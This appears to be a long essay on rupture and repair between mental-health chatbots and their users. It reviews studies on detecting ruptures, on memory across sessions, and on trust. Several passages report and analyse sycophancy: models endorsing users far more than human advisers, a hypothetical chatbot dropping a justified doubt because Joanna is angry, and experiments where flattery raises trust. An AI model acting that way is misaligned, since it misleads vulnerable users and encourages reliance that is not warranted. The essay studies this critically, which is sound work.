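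Clinicians who knew the 3RS well chose the category in the answer key 80.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the others, so the score depends partly on knowing the manual. Years of experience made no detectable difference. In one scenario, which the researchers had written to show a user defending herself against the chatbot, all seven clinicians who saw it chose minimal response instead. The answer key may be wrong, or five typed turns may be too few to settle the question. One clinician said that short answers could mean disengagement, or could just be how that client talks.

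The models' instructions also told them to identify the type of rupture, and every scenario contained one. The test therefore could not measure whether the models would notice a rupture in a conversation that is mostly fine, as a chatbot in use must, or how often they would identify ruptures that weren't there.

Lee and colleagues also asked the models and clinicians for their reasons. The models mostly quoted a phrase from the user and attached a label to it. The clinicians considered the whole exchange and what was missing from it, such as tone of voice, and they were more willing to say that they weren't sure. A model that relies on explicit phrases should do well when users complain, but it may do less well with someone like Marta, who agreed to keep a worry diary when she didn't want to.

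### Repairing it in one reply

The clinicians gave the models' repairs an average of 2.99 out of 5 across 462 ratings. The models differed little, and the best one varied by scenario.

Clinicians' most common criticism was that the replies acknowledged the problem and then went straight to a solution, before the user had said what the problem was like for them. Clinicians also disliked the models' assumptions. A reply might tell a user how much pain she was in when she hadn't mentioned any, and if the guess was wrong, the sympathy would be misplaced too. Others thought the replies were superficial, or kept pushing the chatbot's plan when a user wanted to give some background first. Several compared the replies to a textbook or a flow chart.

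Some of the clinicians were pleasantly surprised. They said the replies recognised the rupture, included some evidence-based elements and didn't make matters worse. One considered them a fairly effective first step. Another was less sure that anything had been resolved but thought the replies pointed in the right direction.

The models also tended to reuse a few strategies. ChatGPT told the user that their guardedness made sense in 10 of its 21 replies, and Gemini changed the task or goal in 11. Claude varied its strategies more and most often acknowledged the chatbot's part in the problem. Together, the clinicians used all ten strategies. They usually described a sequence of validating the client's reaction, explaining something or asking a question, and then seeing how the client responded.

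Some of this gap comes from the study's design. The models had to pick a single strategy and write the next message in one sentence, which leaves little room to validate, explain and explore. These instructions may have produced some of the haste and shallowness, but they don't explain the models' assumptions, since asking a user how she feels takes no more words than telling her.

Nobody rated the clinicians' own responses, so we also don't know how one-sentence repairs by experienced therapists would have scored. The clinicians' comments suggest they knew that AI had written the replies, and 8 of the 22 had a negative view of AI in counselling. The results suggest that current models can write a passable first reply to a rupture that someone has pointed out to them.

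### Repair over a simulated session

Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how repair unfolds over many turns in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*. They built ALLY, a simulation in which the language model GPT-6 Luna plays both the client and the counsellor in a CBT session.

One simulated client is Marcus, who is 39 and loves films but fears that a cinema will ask him to leave because he comes alone. Before the session starts, the program infers from his profile that he expects listeners to judge him for having no company if he explains this fear. It then lists things a counsellor might do that would touch on this expectation, such as asking for details, and describes a hurtful and a safe way of doing each. The hurtful way to ask for details is to press Marcus when he hesitates, and the safe way is to explain why the details might help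 and let him decide how much to say.

The counsellor is given only Marcus's intake form, a plan of 12 to 14 goals for the session, and the conversation. After each of its messages, a part of the program on the client's side judges whether the message hurt him. Fixed rules then update a hidden record of the alliance, which can be intact, in a micro rupture, in a major rupture or under repair. A mild hurt opens a micro rupture. A clear hurt causes a major rupture, as does any second hurt while a micro rupture is open. Marcus's replies depend on this record. When the alliance is strained, he becomes vague and puts himself down, while another client might turn hostile.

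On the counsellor's side, an observer reads the conversation before each message and judges whether there is a rupture and how serious it is. The counsellor responds to a micro rupture with a single check-in, for instance by adjusting the exercise or asking how the client feels about it. For a major rupture, it stops the planned work, then mentions the change it has noticed, explores what felt difficult, acknowledges its own part, and agrees with the client on a new way to continue.

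In the session with Marcus, the counsellor asks several times for the exact thoughts and bodily sensations he had at home. He says nothing comes to mind and it's probably nothing. The counsellor notices that his answers have become shorter and asks what that part of the conversation was like for him. He says he felt pushed for details after saying it was hard to picture. The counsellor admits that it kept asking, and asks what would be more comfortable. Marcus would like it to ask what he wants to talk about and to accept it if he isn't sure.

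After a full repair, the program records what it has learned and revises the rest of the plan. It distinguishes clients who object to how the counsellor does something from those who refuse to do it at all. Marcus objected only to the manner, so the counsellor keeps the same CBT technique but lets him sketch his fear however he likes, instead of mapping one anxious episode in detail as planned.

The rules also set two conditions for when a major rupture is over. First, either the counsellor has dropped the hurtful move or made it safely, or someone has put the hurt into words and the counsellor has treated the client in the opposite way to what he feared. Second, the counsellor has sent at least two messages during the repair that did not hurt the client.

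Chai and colleagues ran 228 sessions. The observer detected 95 of the 117 micro ruptures (81.2%) and 57 of the 59 major ones (96.6%) within the counsellor's next two turns. It raised a false alarm in only 0.5% of turns without a rupture, a rate that Lee and colleagues' test could not measure. The program classified 55 of 57 major ruptures as resolved, and 223 of the 228 sessions still completed their plan.

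The researchers warn against generalising the detection rates to real counselling, or even to other simulations. The simulated clients show strain through markers that the program assigned them from the 3RS, so they probably show it more clearly than real people, who may hide it. The same model also wrote both the clients' hints and the observer's judgements of them, and it may detect its own hints easily.

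The figure for resolved ruptures needs even more caution. Under the rules, a rupture ends once someone has named the hurt and the counsellor has behaved differently, and the counsellor's four steps are designed to achieve this. A high score therefore shows that the steps fit the rules, as Chai and colleagues acknowledge. A real client like Marcus could go through all four steps and still decide not to come back.

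To test whether repair improved the sessions, the researchers removed it for 100 of the clients. The average rating of the counselling fell from 4.84 to 4.22 on a scale from 0 to 6. When the counsellor could repair ruptures but not revise its plan, the rating fell only to 4.66. GPT-6 Luna rated the sessions it had itself produced. A model from a different company also ranked ALLY above five other collections of simulated counselling, so a model's preference for its own output is unlikely to explain that ranking. But the ratings still reflect what language models regard as good counselling, and there were no real clients whose improvement could be measured.

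Human judges gave more moderate ratings. Twenty licensed therapists assessed 20 episodes of rupture and repair, with five therapists rating each episode. Their average ratings on five-point scales were 3.72 for how realistic the ruptures were, 3.52 for the plan of repair, 3.54 for the counsellor's responses, 3.58 for the client's responses and 3.63 for the revised plan. Of the ratings for the counsellor's responses, 53% were 4 or 5. These averages are higher than the 2.99 in Lee and colleagues' study, but this doesn't show that longer repairs work better, because the therapists in that study rated how effective a reply would be, while these therapists rated how plausible or appropriate an episode was.

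### Which steps the models perform

This evidence suggests that current models can begin a repair by acknowledging the rupture, telling the user that their reaction makes sense, and changing the task, at least when the user has said what is wrong. That would be enough for the woman who told her chatbot that she missed her sister. One of Lee and colleagues' clinicians was wary of such repairs because a chatbot that changes only after a complaint seems to be making frantic amends rather than paying attention.

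The evidence is weaker for the steps before and after. A model has to notice that a user has gone quiet or become too agreeable, and the only good results for this come from simulated clients who give clear signs. It then has to ask what went wrong and wait for the answer. ALLY's counsellor does this because its program stops the session and sets exploration as a goal. The models in Lee and colleagues' study were free to choose their response, and they sometimes explored the problem but often went straight to reassurance or a new plan. A general-purpose assistant has no program like ALLY's unless its developer has built one.

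Finally, the model has to judge whether the repair worked. ALLY checks whether each step has succeeded before moving to the next. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that chatbots keep a record of the repairs they have tried, so as not to repeat them, and hand the user over to a clinician if the strain continues. Handover is most needed when a person is suicidal, psychotic or manic. According to *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models*, evidence so far suggests that language models do not manage ruptures safely in these cases.

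Both studies are limited to single conversations. Lee and colleagues' scenarios stop after the chatbot's next message, and ALLY's sessions last at most 40 exchanges, after which the client never returns. A rupture like Marta's, which began in one session and became apparent in the next, could not have happened in either study.

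## Repair when the chatbot does not remember the last session

The woman who argued with her chatbot about her sister opened the app again the next evening. Suppose she had also complained that it gave advice before asking her anything, and the chatbot had apologised and promised to ask first from then on. Whether that promise affects the second conversation depends on what the product carries over from the first.

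### What a language model keeps

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer fixes during training. When the woman types a message, a program computes the reply from the weights and the text it receives with the message, normally the conversation so far. Her conversation doesn't change the weights, so nothing from it carries over if she starts a new one. If she continues yesterday's conversation, the old text is still there, up to the maximum length the model can process. Someone who keeps one long thread for her troubles therefore has a sort of memory, even if the product has no memory feature.

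Companies do train later models on some conversations. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user has turned that setting off. But this training doesn't give the later model a record of what an earlier one promised the user. In its privacy guidance for Copilot, Microsoft describes training as a way to learn general relationships in language without memorising particular conversations.

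A product has to save text outside the model and insert it into a later conversation to carry anything over. This carried memory may be a list of notes about the user, a running summary, or the old conversations themselves, which the program can search.

Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, built a memory system from outsiders' accounts of how commercial assistants work. At the end of each session, their assistant could add facts about the user to a store or delete them, and a filter excluded passing remarks. Before each reply, the program assembled up to 6,144 tokens of stored text, or very roughly 4,500 words. It put the user's profile first, then summaries of the latest session and at most four older ones, then notes arranged by topic. When the text was too long, it dropped the oldest summaries first. A promise would have been lost within a month unless it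 had passed the filter as a fact worth keeping.

### Which assistants carry memory

Most of the main general-purpose assistants now remember information between sessions, usually by default. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes two parts, the "saved memories" that a user has asked for and insights drawn from past chats. When the second part reached free users, the technology news site BGR reported that both were on by default except in the EU, and that the past-chat feature was also off by default in some other European countries. Anthropic extended memory to all Claude users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here’s how to use it*.

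Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts and off for organisations until an owner enables it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Microsoft also turns memory on by default for signed-in Copilot users in most countries. Google announced in August 2025, in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, that Gemini would learn from past chats by default. Meta's assistant has a similar feature.

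| Assistant | Carried memory | Health information | Chats that add nothing to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default outside Europe | May enter memory if the user mentions it | Temporary chats |
| Claude | On by default for individuals | Kept out unless the user opts in | Incognito chats |
| Copilot | On by default in most countries | Excluded by design, whatever the settings | Chats while signed out |
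| Gemini | On by default | No unprompted assumptions, but available if the user asks | Temporary chats |

Chatbots therefore start each session with no memory of earlier ones only in some settings and for some users. These users include anyone who turns memory off or uses a temporary chat to keep a painful subject private. They also include many Europeans who use ChatGPT, if BGR's account of the defaults still holds. Most respondents in the Belgian survey of chatbot users used ChatGPT, so it may have had no memory of their earlier sessions unless they had switched that feature on.

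For mental-health support, how a chatbot's memory treats health information matters more than its general memory default. By default, Anthropic keeps health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of Claude's memory. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, a notice lets the user opt in. If she does, Claude saves such information from then on, but nothing from before. Copilot has no such option. According to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Gemini should not bring up a user's health unprompted but will discuss it if she asks.

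An assistant could therefore have a note of the woman's job and how long she likes its answers to be, but nothing about her low mood. Her complaint about hasty advice might be saved as a "communication preference", which Claude's memory does keep, without the reason for it. When people discuss their mental health with an assistant that has memory, it may often have very little stored about that subject.

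### Why a repair might end with the session

For chatbots without carried memory, there is an argument that they cannot fully repair a rupture.

1. Repairing a rupture includes an undertaking to act differently.
2. An undertaking needs something that lasts until the time comes to keep it.
3. A chatbot without carried memory has nothing that lasts.
4. Its repairs therefore end with the session.

A repair includes a promise when it involves an agreement about later work or a fault that is likely to recur. Marta's therapist agreed to accept voice messages in place of the worry diary. If she had asked for the diary again a week later, Marta could fairly have concluded that they had repaired nothing. Similarly, when a client complains about a habit, such as giving advice too soon, an apology hardly answers the complaint if the habit continues. But when a therapist clears up a misunderstanding,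 the repair is complete once the client understands her. The woman's chatbot misread what she wanted, and that repair was complete once it had corrected itself and helped her plan the call.

To keep a promise, the promiser needs some record of it that affects what they do. The record doesn't have to be a vivid memory, since people keep promises with the help of calendars and alarms. On a stricter view, someone must also be answerable if the promise is broken. Marta can reproach a therapist who forgets, and the therapist will owe her an explanation. A chatbot can produce a second apology as easily as the first, so it probably fails this test with or without memory.

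When a chatbot does not remember earlier sessions, the model's weights last from one session to the next, but a user's session changes neither them nor anything else that lasts. If the chatbot promises a woman one evening that it will ask questions before giving advice, the promise has no effect on the second evening. If the model usually asks questions first, it will probably do so again, and she will think it has kept its word. If it usually hurries to give advice, as the chatbots in Scholich and colleagues' comparison did, it will probably hurry again, however contrite it sounded.

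A chatbot that does not remember past sessions can complete a repair that requires nothing from it later, but a repair that depends on the chatbot changing its behavior lasts only until the session ends.

### What the user, the notes and the developer can carry

One reply is that the woman remembers even if the chatbot has no record. She can begin the second evening by typing that she wants questions before advice, which restores the promise. In ChatGPT, she can also add this to her custom instructions, which the software applies to later chats.

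Users do seem to remember parts of these conversations. In the Ash pilot, Hull and colleagues adapted a questionnaire about how clients think about their therapists between sessions. Users gave average ratings of 5.8 for recalling specific statements by Ash and 5.5 for Ash coming to mind when they were distressed. The researchers interpret these ratings to mean that both experiences were moderately characteristic of users, and comparable to scores from psychotherapy. Ash also gives users an automatic summary after each conversation, which may have helped them recall what it said. The ratings don't show whether people recalled repairs, helpful remarks or hurtful ones.

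The repair partly survives because the user remembers it, but she has to notice when the chatbot has broken its promise and restate it, possibly every evening. A user who was too deferential to complain the first time is unlikely to do this. Remembering can also make things worse, since someone who clearly remembers a promise will mind more when the chatbot breaks it.

The strongest reply to this argument is that a chatbot's promise can have a lasting effect if the program saves a note such as "ask before advising" and inserts it into the next conversation. This requires the software to save, retrieve and insert the note correctly, and the model to act on it. Min and colleagues labelled the inserted notes as background so that the model would not mistake them for a new message from the user. This is a sensible precaution, but a model might give background less weight than a new request.

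Min and colleagues also ran a small check on whether advice follows from notes. One simulated user talked for 30 sessions to ChatGPT 5.4-mini, which had a database for its notes. The researchers used an automatic classifier to compare the advice in the second half of the sessions with the model's notes at the time. Of 56 recommendations, two followed from a note, two contradicted one, and 52 did neither. The classifier may have missed some influence, since advice can draw on a note without following from it logically, and one simulated user is very little evidence. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a saved note will determine what a model does.

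Finally, a developer can fix some faults without a record of the individual. If thousands of users complain about hasty advice, the company can retrain the model or change its standing instructions, and the woman will benefit along with everyone else. The commitment then comes from the company, which lasts beyond the session and can be held responsible for keeping it. This works for common faults, but it won't help someone who hates being called brave because her father used the word. The chatbot's own apology and promise to do better don't commit the company to anything, and nobody there will know about them unless someone reviews the conversation.

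### Amnesia, handover, deletion and replacement

Suppose Marta's therapist has amnesia and forgets each session before the next. She keeps excellent notes, including the voice messages and Marta's tendency to agree to things she doesn't want, and reads them before Marta comes in. This therapist can keep her promises, and it would be odd to say that her repairs last only until the end of the session. So a repair can last even if the therapist doesn't remember it, provided the notes are good and she always reads them.

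But the notes are good because the therapist understood what mattered when she wrote them. A filter that stores only facts might record that Marta prefers voice messages and leave out that she sometimes says yes without meaning it. The next time Marta agreed too quickly, the therapist would find no reason in the notes to doubt her. Marta might also notice a difference whenever she mentions how uncomfortable that fourth session was, because her therapist could only say that she had read about it.

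In another version, Marta's therapist leaves and a colleague takes over her file. He knows the goals and tasks, and he can read that his predecessor promised to ask before setting homework, but he didn't make that promise himself. A good therapist would tell Marta that he has read about it and would like to work the same way, which is a new promise with the same content. They would have to rebuild most of the bond.

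A chatbot that runs on the same model and has good notes resembles a therapist with amnesia, because its manner stays much the same from week to week even though it does not remember the last session. If the model has changed, the chatbot resembles a colleague who has taken over the case.

A user who deletes a chatbot's memory probably does so for privacy and doesn't mean to release it from an agreement, such as one not to give hasty advice. If she did mean to, the chatbot would not wrong her by breaking it. Memory controls also differ between products. In Claude, pausing memory keeps the notes without using them, while resetting it erases them permanently. Turning off personalisation in Copilot erases its memories but leaves old conversations visible. In ChatGPT, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes a subject less likely to come up but does not delete the chat it came from.

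In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat does not delete the notes saved from it. A user who deletes a chat about a bad evening might then find the chatbot acting on a preference without the conversation that explained it. Notes can also disappear without the user doing anything. If a university provides Claude accounts under an organisation plan, an administrator who switches memory off deletes every member's notes at once, and a student could lose the record of weeks of agreed work.

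Replacing the model does the opposite, because the notes stay the same but a different model uses them. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, the company gave paying subscribers the old model back. Users' past conversations were still available, and what they missed was largely GPT-4o's manner, which came from its weights. The protests came from people upset enough to post, so they don't show how common the feeling was among ChatGPT's users, or among those who relied on it for their mental health.

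A company can also replace a chatbot's notes while keeping the same model. When Anthropic moved users to a new memory system, it advised those who thought something was missing to export their old memory and paste it back in, highlighting the missing part. They could export it until 9 September 2026. A user could do this only if she noticed the loss, and she had to restore the chatbot's record of their conversations herself.

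### Sixty simulated sessions with memory

Even when a chatbot keeps notes between sessions, they may not improve its support. Min and colleagues tested this with simulated users because it would be dangerous to wait for real people to have a crisis. Twenty-two people donated at least six months of conversations with a general-purpose assistant. The researchers used a language model to turn each person's history into a character with a background, concerns and a writing style. They varied each character's tone and health knowledge to create 1,584 versions, then ran every version through three kinds of crisis and three conditions, for a total of 14,256 simulations.

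Each simulation had 60 sessions, mostly about ordinary life. In two of the three conditions, the user disclosed a crisis (suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety) at session 30. The user never mentioned it again in one of these conditions and came back to it one to three times in the other. The third condition had no crisis. Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters, played the assistant and had the memory system described above.

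The researchers determined with three mental-health professionals what kind of advice suits each stage after a crisis. A person still in danger needs help getting through the next hour, while someone who has calmed down and is asking about next steps needs a plan and a connection to other support. Advice was premature if the person wasn't ready for it and hadn't asked for it, for example if it pressed long-term commitments on someone still shaken. It lagged if it still focused on calming down when the person was ready for more.

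After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same simulations. The rate was highest (18.4%) for users who came back to the crisis and then stalled, showing strong distress and disengaging, and lower (10.1%) for those who came back ready to take a next step. The stalled users' behavior may well be what the rupture literature calls withdrawal, which would mean the assistant was most likely to press ahead with users who were withdrawing.

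The assistant rarely gave harmful advice. Only 1.8% of sessions after a crisis or a return to it contained anything the professionals counted as unproductive, while 69% contained at least one thing they recommended. The larger problem was missing support, most often a follow-up or a plan for next steps. When the user never raised the crisis again, sessions lacked expected support 59% of the time after suicidal thoughts, 61% after self-harm and 83% after anxiety. When the user did raise it, the figures fell to 31%, 38% and 67%. Support evidently depended a good deal on the user raising the crisis, although the assistant's memory system could have prompted it to raise the crisis itself.

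Therapists keep their promises after a difficult session by following up, so this is the best available evidence that memory alone does not ensure the later half of a repair. The evidence is indirect because the researchers inserted crises rather than ruptures, and the assistant had made no particular promise to break. The users were simulated, language models labelled the conversations with humans checking samples, and nobody measured whether anyone would have felt better. Gemma 4 is also smaller than the models behind the leading assistants, which might do better.

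The study can't show whether memory made the support better or worse, because every simulated assistant had memory and none was tested with it switched off. Min and colleagues are also cautious about interpreting the omissions, since a user who never mentions a crisis again may not want to hear about it. They do not recommend more intervention by default.

### What memory changes for goals, tasks and the bond

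A chatbot that remembers earlier sessions spares the user from settling the same goal twice. Without that memory, the woman might say the next week that her sister had been short with her on the phone, and again get a list of ways to keep difficult relatives at a distance. A note that she wants to be closer to her sister would make the chatbot more likely to start from that goal. But goals change, and a chatbot relying on a note can keep working toward an old one. In the simulations, when anxious users were ready to move on and never mentioned the crisis again, 42% of the assistant's advice lagged behind them. The researchers suspect that it had trouble telling everyday stress from renewed distress.

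Tasks probably depend most on memory, because much of the work of therapy takes place between sessions. If Marta agreed with a chatbot to write down her worries on the bus, somebody would have to ask the next evening how it went. The chatbot can't ask without a record of the agreement, and Marta, who doesn't like to object, might let the task lapse.

Of the parts of the working alliance, the bond seems to need memory of past sessions least. Woebot ran on scripts, and its users reported a bond within five days of starting. People who missed GPT-4o missed its manner, though they still had their transcripts. Cadena and colleagues expect a system to use the client's long-term history only at the highest of their three levels, so in their scheme a chatbot can seem warm without it. A lack of memory can still strain the bond, for example when someone has to describe an assault from the beginning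 every time.

Memory also reduces users' privacy. The most helpful notes would be about illness, family and fear, which many people would least like a company to hold. Microsoft advises Copilot users not to share anything confidential or sensitive that they would not want it to use, including their health status. If a user's settings allow personalised advertising and personalisation is on, Microsoft also uses her Copilot conversation history to tailor the advertisements she sees. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. A user who switches memory off to protect her privacy loses notes she could use to hold a chatbot to its promises.

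Memory can also make errors last. Without it, a misunderstanding affects only the conversation in which it occurs, but once the software has saved it as a fact, it can affect every later conversation. When Min and colleagues had a language model extract facts from the donated conversations, human checkers judged 84% of a sample to be faithful to the source. The team extracted these facts to build the simulated users, but an assistant with memory has to extract facts in much the same way. Min and colleagues also cite studies in which longer histories were associated with repeated questions, irrelevant references to the past and more sycophancy.

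Suppose the chatbot had saved "wants distance from her sister" before the woman corrected it, and did not save the correction. It could apologise on Monday and make the same mistake on Thursday, and she would not know why. She could check her settings, but she might not find the note. In ChatGPT, for example, the memory summary doesn't list everything the software may draw on, and the sources shown under a reply may not include everything that shaped it.

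## Whether a repaired rupture is evidence of trust

Even if a chatbot carries its promise over to the next evening and the repair lasts, the argument's fourth premise, that a repaired rupture shows well-placed trust, could still be false. It assumes that the woman came back because she trusts the chatbot, and adds that she is right to trust it.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Trust, on her account, is reliance on another person's good will, so someone who trusts can be betrayed. In one of her examples, someone has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop, and customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, anxiously, after they have stopped trusting it. In another, Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed,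 but he would not have let them down.

Baier also thought that we usually trust a person with something in particular. Someone who confides her troubles to a friend trusts the friend to listen and keep them private, but not to solve them without asking. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind her motives.

If trust means relying on another's good will, it is doubtful whether anyone can properly trust a chatbot, since there is no good evidence that chatbots have good will. People can still take that attitude towards one, like the user who felt betrayed by a chatbot's refusal.

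Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They treat reliance as behaviour, which trust makes more likely but doesn't determine. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, and Baier's customers rely on a shop they don't trust. This is the more useful definition for chatbots because we can apply it without deciding what, if anything, a chatbot feels.

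### Alliance, attachment and habit

An alliance score partly measures trust, since Bordin thought every bond contained some. But a user can agree with a chatbot about goals and find it pleasant while telling it nothing she would mind a stranger reading. It is also common to trust someone with little or no bond, as most people do when they trust a surgeon with their lives after one short meeting.

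Attachment means wanting something's company and missing it when it is gone. Some of the people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o were clearly attached to it. Attachment doesn't require trust, since a person can love a brother and still not trust him enough to lend him money. Habit requires even less. Someone may open an app at eleven because they opened it at eleven yesterday, without any view about whether it is good for them.

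A user may return to a chatbot out of trust, attachment, habit or the lack of anything better, and the company's records would show the same return in each case.

### Calibration

Lee and See take the idea of calibration from earlier research on automation. Calibration is how well a person's trust corresponds to what a system can do, and trust is well placed when it is calibrated. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability. Their examples include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capability, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

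They also distinguish the resolution of trust from its functional specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a chatbot became much worse after an update and its users trusted it almost as much as before, their trust would have poor resolution. Functional specificity is how far someone trusts particular functions separately. The woman who argued with her sister might be right to trust her chatbot to suggest a way of opening a phone call. She would have less reason to trust it to know what her sister's silence meant, and trusting it to decide whether her low mood needs a doctor could be dangerous.

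A single trust or alliance rating mixes all of these together. A questionnaire that only the user fills in also can't establish whether her trust is calibrated, because calibration depends on how her attitude relates to the chatbot's behaviour.

### What staying after a complaint can show

Baier compares trust to air, which we notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted. Similarly, Aghakhani and Rezapour found that many Reddit posts about AI and mental health never mentioned whether the poster trusted the AI. If a user has never had a problem with her chatbot, a high score doesn't show whether her trust would survive one, whereas a user who has complained and stayed has put her trust to some test.

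She has also seen the chatbot make a mistake and seen what it did next, so she is better placed to judge its limits than someone who has seen only its successes. This is a good reason to take the fourth premise seriously, and it would apply equally to a therapist, a car mechanic or an autopilot.

Complaining to a chatbot and continuing to use it is weaker evidence of trust than complaining to a therapist and staying in therapy, because the user risks less. Marta had to risk her therapist's displeasure to complain about the worry diary, but a user who types "no, that's wrong" to a program risks almost nothing.

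Continuing to use a chatbot after a rupture is also weak evidence of trust if the user has no other source of help. Cadena and colleagues cite research showing that even in high-income countries, only 27% of people with depression receive minimally adequate treatment. Someone on a waiting list who returns to a chatbot that has annoyed her may be relying on it without trusting it.

### One rupture with two repairs

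Suppose Joanna tells a chatbot that three of her friends went to the cinema without her, and that all her friends despise her. Earlier in the conversation she mentioned that one of the three, Priya, had driven her home from hospital in the spring. The chatbot replies that this sounds like overgeneralising, a common thinking error, and that her friends probably don't all despise her. Joanna is furious and types that the chatbot has never met these people and talks like a leaflet.

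In one version, the chatbot apologises and agrees with Joanna. It tells her that she knows her friends best, that people who cared about her would have invited her, and that it makes sense to stop making an effort with them. She feels understood, and they plan a weekend for her to spend alone.

In the other version, the chatbot apologises for labelling something that had hurt Joanna. It says it still isn't convinced they all despise her, because Priya drove her home, and asks what Priya said about the cinema. Joanna gives a couple of short answers, then admits she hasn't asked, and they draft a message to Priya.

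Say that Joanna's alliance score was 4.2 before the argument, fell to 2.9, and returned to 4.2 in both versions. The scores are the same for both repairs, and she might well describe both ruptures as resolved on the Post-Session Questionnaire. But if she relies on the chatbot to tell her when she has misjudged people, its agreement is evidence against relying on it, because her anger was enough to change its answer the one time she tested it. She got some evidence that her reliance was justified in the version where the chatbot kept the doubt.

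Even if Priya does despise Joanna, the chatbot shouldn't have given in when the only new information it had was that Joanna was angry. If she had pasted in a message in which Priya called her a burden, it should have changed its view. The woman with the sister also made her chatbot give way, but it was right to do so because she was telling it what she herself wanted, and she has an authority on that subject that Joanna lacks on what her friends feel.

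A repair that keeps the doubt is also harder to achieve. Some people in Joanna's place would close the app, and clinicians disagree about how far a chatbot should go along with a user. The clinicians in Lee and colleagues' study gave current models' repairs only middling ratings. Comparing chatbots by how often alliance scores recover might favor the one that gives in to the user.

To take invented numbers, suppose 100 people use a chatbot that keeps its doubts when it has good reason to, and another 100 use one that usually gives in. After a rupture, 80 of the first group and 90 of the second return and rate the alliance as highly as before. A user picked at random from these 170 has a 47% chance of having the firmer chatbot, down from 50% before we knew she had returned. Her return therefore barely helps us tell which chatbot she has, and it slightly favours the one that gives in.

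Now suppose we count only the returning users whose chatbot kept a justified doubt while they were angry with it, and that 60 of them have the firmer chatbot and 10 have the other. A user picked at random from this group has an 86% chance of having the firmer chatbot. Nearly all of the information comes from what the chatbot did during the rupture.

### Experiments on sycophancy and trust

The assumption that people return more readily to a chatbot that gives in has experimental support. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often language models endorse what a user has done. On average, the 11 models they tested did so 49% more often than human advisers. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, even though the community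 had judged against the poster in every case. The team tested the models in 2025, so the figures don't describe the newest ones.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the one closest to ordinary use, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots, both running on GPT-4o. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the sycophantic one had instructions to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows the difference that the sycophantic chatbot made.

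| What participants rated | Difference with the sycophantic chatbot | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right (1 to 7) | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (1 to 7) | −0.49 | −10% |
| Trust in its ability (0 to 7) | +0.43 | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity (0 to 7) | +0.45 | +9% |
| Quality of its responses (1 to 7) | +0.46 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again (1 to 7) | +0.61 | +13% |

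The trust scale covers both definitions above. Participants rated the chatbot's ability with words such as "dependable" and "capable", which is roughly what Lee and See mean by trust. The integrity items included truthfulness and good will, which are much closer to Baier's definition. Flattery raised both ratings. Participants also described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the other chatbot, so they had little idea that it had been instructed to side with them.

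In another of the experiments, 801 people read a reply about an imagined dispute. An AI had written every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less, by 0.56 points for ability and 1.09 for integrity, but sycophantic replies shifted their judgement about as much as they shifted other participants'. Evidently, people can report being wary of a source and still be influenced by it.

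All of this evidence comes from single conversations, and the comparison was a chatbot that condemned people, so some of the difference in trust may come from disliking condemnation. The effects on trust are also small, less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 7.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison and a longer period in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal dilemmas in which they were considering a questionable choice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers ran each reply through the model a second time to remove validating language.

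People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than the others from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. The chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations, so it can't have been building up information about them. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between chatbot and friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. In the researchers' analysis, the smaller gap was associated with feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful, but not with being more certain about what to do.

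In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each kind of chatbot, without labels, and chose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity, so some users want to hear a different view.

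No participant in these experiments went through a rupture and repair with a chatbot, so the evidence on repair is indirect. It is still relevant, because a chatbot that repairs a rupture by agreeing with the user is doing the same thing that raised trust, perceived understanding and the wish to return in these participants.

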